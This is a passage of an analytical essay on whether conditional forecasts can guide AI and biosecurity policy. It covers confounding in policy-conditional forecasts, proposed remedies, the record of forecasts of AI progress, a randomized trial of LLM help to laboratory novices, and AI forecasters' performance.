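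In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that such prices are badly biased and that acting on them would be a mistake. But he argues that the bias arises only when traders set the price, new information then comes out, and someone uses that information to decide. To avoid this, he proposes that decision-makers announce the time of the decision just before it comes, and that people with inside information be allowed to trade. If the timing is uncertain, he proposes that the market include waiting as an option at each step.

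The warning-incident example follows the order that Hanson warns against. Forecasters give their numbers, an incident happens or doesn't, and then the legislature votes. If the forecasters answered after learning whether there had been an incident, they would say 5% with the law and 10% without it if there had been one, and 0.5% and 1% if there hadn't. Either way, they would estimate that the law halves the risk. Participants in the nuclear study answered in 2024 about policies with deadlines as late as 2030, which leaves years for news to arrive. A legislature that wants to rely on such a survey would do better to have it repeated shortly before the vote, with some respondents who have seen the same intelligence as the government. Even that would not help much if a leader's private motives decided whether the policy was adopted.

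Another remedy is to leave some decisions to chance, which breaks the link between adopting a policy and the reasons for adopting it. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, the organisers refund all bets and decide however they like. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides. Few governments would pass an AI law by coin toss, and Dynomight does not want NATO to decide on no-fly zones this way.

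In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes that a government randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise make. This would do less harm than making changes it doesn't want. He expects random rejection to give good estimates of what happens without a change, though the estimates of what happens with the change could still be somewhat biased.

In the warning-incident example, the lottery lets forecasters recover the law's effect if they compare only cases in which the legislature voted for the law. In those cases, the chance that there has been an incident is two thirds. The risk is 3.5% if the law takes effect and 7% if the lottery blocks it, which shows that the law halves the risk. Forecasters have to leave out ordinary rejections, because few of them follow an incident.

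A survey can ask for a policy's causal effect directly, and can even ask people to imagine that a lottery imposed the policy, but nobody can reward the right answer. Traders in a market can be rewarded for accuracy, but only based on what actually happens. Dynomight proves that if a market cancels bets whenever the final price is below some threshold, no payout rule can make traders always bid what they believe, because the payouts can't depend on what would have happened in the cancelled cases.

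### Conditioning on more variables

In his November 2026 essay, Alexander describes a way to build a causal forecast out of conditional ones. The researcher specifies the other factors that matter, then compares cases that differ only in whether the law passed. In the warning-incident example, the only such factor is whether an incident has occurred, so the researcher asks for the risk with and without the law, first given an incident and then given no incident. Weighting the answers by the 20% and 80% chances of those two conditions gives the correct figures of 1.4% with the law and 2.8% without it. The weights must be the overall chances, because using the two-thirds chance of an incident given the law would reintroduce the confounding.

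With ten yes-or-no factors there are 1,024 combinations, far too many to put to a human panel, but AI forecasters could work through them with some extra computing. Alexander reports that at least one company is trying something like this, but that no studies show how well it works. The experts he spoke to were unenthusiastic about the simpler approach of prompting an AI model to answer the causal question instead of the conditional one. FRI asked the people in its nuclear study to do something close to this.

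Controlling for more factors does not always improve an estimate. Dynomight objects that researchers have to control for every factor that influences both the decision and the outcome, but not for any that the decision influences. Suppose an AI law works entirely by making companies less likely to release dangerous models. A researcher who compares only cases with the same number of dangerous releases will find that the law has no effect. It is often hard to tell which factors to include, and researchers may miss some, such as a leader's hidden motives.

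FRI is using *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test whether AI models can make causal forecasts at all. Researchers can play on repeatedly from the same saved game, with and without one change, and compare the change's actual effect with the forecast. With a real treaty, they could observe only one of the two outcomes. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but sees no obvious reason why the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting should differ between the two. There may be a reason, since a saved game contains every cause of what happens next, while a dossier on a real government leaves some out. Still, the same method could show whether human forecasters can follow an instruction to count only causal effects.

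### Conditional risk as an alarm

Some decisions don't require a causal estimate. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Abaluck (2026) proposes that AI models with read-only access to companies' code, training runs and research notes should forecast the risk of specific disasters if development continues as planned. A high enough forecast would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause. Companies could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a set period.

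One of Abaluck's examples is the probability that a biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, without stronger biosecurity safeguards. The incident would count only if access to the model had substantially contributed to it. This condition excludes unrelated epidemics, but not every kind of confounding. If OpenAI would release the model only after reassuring internal tests, then assuming a release also means assuming good test results, and the forecast will be lower than the risk of releasing the model whatever the tests showed. Giving forecasters access to the company's research reduces this problem, for the same reason that Hanson wants insiders to trade.

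Abaluck acknowledges that regulators would ideally know how each possible response would change the risk. But he thinks those forecasts would depend heavily on the details of the response. He thinks forecasts of risk on the current path are better at showing that something must be done, although they "do not reveal the right action". He argues that if the risk of human extinction within a year exceeded 10%, regulators would have to act immediately. They would still not know whether a pause would lower the risk to 1%, or only to 9% because less careful developers elsewhere would carry on.

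The same distinction applies to the biorisk study's figures. The rise from 0.3% to 1.25% is a reason for governments to prepare for AI that can help amateurs make viruses, even if some of the rise reflects other dangers in a world with such AI. The fall to 0.4% is a reason to choose closed weights and DNA screening only to the extent that those safeguards would cause the fall.

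## What evidence there is that the forecasts are accurate

A forecast of what a safeguard would achieve can be wrong about the baseline risk, the chance that the stated condition will be met, or how much the risk changes if it is. In the biorisk study, the baseline is a 0.3% risk of an epidemic, the condition depends on the date by which AI can do what a scenario assumes, and the changes are a rise to 1.25% and a fall to 0.4%. Forecasters have predicted such dates badly. One good experiment provides evidence about forecasts of effects, and there is hardly any way to check the baseline.

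### When AI would reach the stated abilities

Most participants in the biorisk study thought AI would not match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched that team by April 2025, two months after the survey closed. FRI thinks AI has probably also reached another capability in the study, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

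The missed date does not by itself show that the experts' 1.5% forecast is wrong. They gave 1.5% as the risk if AI passes the test, and that estimate could be correct however early AI passes.

The two errors may still be connected. People who expected AI to pass in the 2030s may have pictured the AI of the 2030s, with many other abilities that would help an amateur. A model that passes in 2025 may lack those abilities, in which case the test result is a weaker sign of danger than they supposed. The scenario specified a result in early 2026, but participants had to imagine this even though most of them thought it unlikely.

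Forecasters have underestimated AI in other subjects too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 that have resolved. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and domain experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of that happening by then. But both groups overestimated progress on hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was.

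Newer evidence also suggests that forecasters underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. According to Alexander, top forecasters had given AI a 5% chance that summer of solving one during the year.

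The best counterexample is a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and its social media, who forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%, and that they slightly overestimated progress on a software benchmark. But although they were right about most benchmarks, they underestimated how soon AI would seem able to help non-experts with biology. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

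### How much AI helped novices in a laboratory

A randomized trial can test a forecast of an effect because it creates two groups that differ only by chance and gives only one of them the help being studied. Active Site's trial is a rare case in which forecasters predicted such an effect and then learned the result.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading LLMs, including o3, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The main question was how many would complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters,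 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasters clearly expected too many successes with LLMs, since 27% would have been about 21 people and only four succeeded. Whether they were also wrong about the effect of LLMs depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. Their medians imply that LLMs would multiply the success rate by 2.25. Hong and colleagues found a ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial was too small to rule out a doubling. The medians also imply a gain of 15 percentage points. A rough interval calculated from the trial's counts runs from a loss of nine points to a gain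 of six, which rules out a gain that large.

The LLMs may still have helped. Participants who had them got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. In a post hoc analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated improvement on a typical task was about 1.4-fold, though the result is also compatible with no benefit. The trial's designers had misjudged the difficulty even more than the forecasters did, planning for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%.

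The superforecasters' median forecasts were closest to the actual rates, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then the virologists'. That order is suggestive, but the groups were small and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. The virologists were also closer than the superforecasters on the proportional effect of LLMs, which is what a relative risk expresses. Their medians imply that LLMs would increase the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that LLMs would double it.

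Hong and colleagues mention earlier research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science. If they do the same with safeguards, FRI's estimates of how much policies reduce risk are too high. One laboratory trial can't establish whether they do, because it tested the effect of help from AI, not the effect of safeguards.

After learning the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Their median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 people lowering their forecast, 30 keeping it the same and nine raising it. The median forecast was 0.7% when they were asked to suppose that a future trial found success rates of 25% with LLMs and 5% without. So the forecasters thought that the trial's results were relevant to the risk, but that a fivefold increase in the success rate would raise the risk much less than fivefold.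 The trial cannot test that second judgment, because the risk also depends on how many people want to cause an outbreak, whether they can get materials, and whether anyone stops them.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) is a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, based on participants' conversations with the LLMs and their laboratory notebooks. It found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice that 2026 models no longer give, and that they coped worse with poorly written prompts. Some failures that looked like a lack of hands-on skill therefore probably began with the AI's mistakes, and a trial of newer models could find a larger benefit. Parry and colleagues' respondents, who had seen the first result, may have overcorrected when they expected only 7% of an LLM group to succeed in a 2026 repeat.

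### Rare outcomes, years away

The baseline is the hardest of the three quantities to check. Most evidence that some people forecast well comes from questions that resolve within one to six months, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. But their question about nuclear catastrophe runs for two decades. Researchers have studied some longer forecasts, but generally on subjects with plenty of data, such as economic output or defence spending.

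Forecasters also get very little feedback on rare events. In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred. The chance of that was 80% if the estimate was right and 98% if the true figure was 2%, so the outcome favours the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.2. A century of such surveys would be more informative, but the world would change a good deal over that time.

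For the biorisk study, suppose one person thinks the annual risk is 0.3% and another thinks it is 1.5%:

```
1 year without an epidemic       0.997 / 0.985          ≈ 1.01
190 years without an epidemic    (0.997 / 0.985)^190    ≈ 10
```

At a constant risk, it would take about 190 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the person with the lower forecast by ten to one. An epidemic in 2028 would immediately favour the person with the higher forecast by five to one, but policymakers hope to avoid that outcome.

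So far, accuracy on short-term questions has not shown whose long-term forecasts to trust, although the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had hoped it would. In the 2022 tournament, FRI found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. Individual forecasters also did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The medians of everyone's forecasts were considerably more accurate, but even they did not clearly beat extending the trend. The comparison is of little use for catastrophes, because a rule that always predicts no change will score very well until a catastrophe happens.

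The choice of respondents also matters when nothing can correct their answers. According to *We don't know how concerned experts are*, FRI invited about 1,500 experts to the biorisk study and only 46 (3%) completed it. FRI had told them to expect five to 15 hours of work. People who accept such an offer may be more worried than their colleagues, or just more interested in forecasting, and the direction of any bias is unclear.

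Researchers who build risk models face the same shortage of evidence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to derive common limits for AI companies from the expected harm of misuse. It gives an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks but concludes that the evidence on biological risk is too limited to support a numerical estimate. The 0.3% may be a fair summary of what 46 informed people believe, but no independent estimate is good enough to test it against.

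### Predicting other people's forecasts

FRI uses reciprocal scoring as a partial substitute for waiting for real outcomes. This method rewards participants for predicting what others will forecast. In theory, participants who expect the others to reason well should try to work out the right answer. Williams and colleagues cite earlier research in which reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as accurate as those from participants who were rewarded for matching real outcomes.

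In the nuclear study, FRI ranked participants by how closely they had predicted the median expert's forecasts. Superforecasters predicted the experts' median forecast for catastrophe more accurately than the experts did, even though their own median was a fifth as high. They disagreed with the experts despite having a good idea of what the experts would say. Experts were better at predicting their colleagues' forecasts for the events in the first survey.

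These scores don't show whether the high or the low estimates of risk deserve more trust. The third of experts who were worst at predicting the group's forecast of catastrophe gave a median forecast of 25% themselves, compared with 2% for the best third. That seems to count against the high estimates. But experts who did well at predicting the group's forecasts of the events generally gave higher estimates of catastrophe. Williams and colleagues found no significant correlation between either kind of score and forecasts of how effective policies would be. Experts with more years in the field expected policies to achieve less, but experience doesn't prove accuracy either.

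The method's weakness is that a whole group can be wrong together. Someone who predicted in December 2024 that AI researchers would say 2054 for a Millennium-type problem would have earned a perfect reciprocal score, even though that answer was 28 years too late. Williams and colleagues say the evidence linking reciprocal scores to accuracy is limited and may not extend to long-range questions.

Consensus can also come from people copying each other. In the survey about the Active Site trial, forecasts of an outbreak moved much closer together after participants saw both the results and one another's answers. The survey can't separate the effect of the new evidence from the effect of seeing other people's opinions.

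### Whether the forecasts are of practical use

Some critics think this kind of forecasting has too little practical value to justify its funding. They object that forecasting organisations claim to have influenced decisions without showing that they did, or that the influence did any good. Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, says in reply that FRI's work has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up capabilities and that FRI has advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential.

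Rosenberg gives one public example of a forecast influencing a funding decision. FRI's 2022 tournament predicted that AI would soon exhaust most existing benchmarks, which he says helped persuade the grantmaker Coefficient Giving to fund better ones. He compares FRI to suppliers of general information such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are widespread and hard to measure. Since governments and philanthropists are spending billions on AI policy, he thinks it reasonable to spend a very small share of that money on finding out which beliefs about AI are right.

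He also accepts several of the criticisms, including that FRI still struggles to fit policy-conditional forecasts to what decision-makers need. His reply makes a fair case for measuring AI progress but gives less support to the estimates of policy effects. The benchmark example includes no such estimates, and outsiders can't assess the confidential ones. Even proof that officials had acted on a forecast would not show that it was accurate.

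### AI forecasters

Rosenberg is optimistic partly because he expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. On ordinary questions, AI has largely caught up with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgment about one-off events.

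Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024, so FRI has to estimate statistically how people would have done on later questions. FRI lists this among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. By November, Alexander was reporting that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, citing FRI's benchmark and the Metaculus Cup, a separate forecasting competition.

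A more serious limitation for policy is that ForecastBench's resolved questions lean towards the shortest time horizons, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes. Matching human forecasters on those questions is weak evidence that an AI model can accurately forecast the chance of a catastrophe by 2050, for the same reasons that people's short-range accuracy is weak evidence of their long-range accuracy.

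AI models also did poorly on conditional questions in FRI's earlier test, which Alexander describes as a sort of failure to fully grasp the concept. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement. In November 2026 they would not guess whether AI had passed the average smart person at conditional forecasting, but they thought it was still behind top superforecasters.

FRI is working on a benchmark that should, within a few months, give a better measure of how well AI models make conditional forecasts. Until then, it is unknown how well the models behind the conditional forecasts in its Automated AI Risk Outlook do this. Good results on the benchmark would support using AI to make conditional forecasts when the condition will be met soon and the outcome will follow soon after. FRI needs something like its *Freeciv* experiments to test whether the models can also predict what a policy would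 cause.
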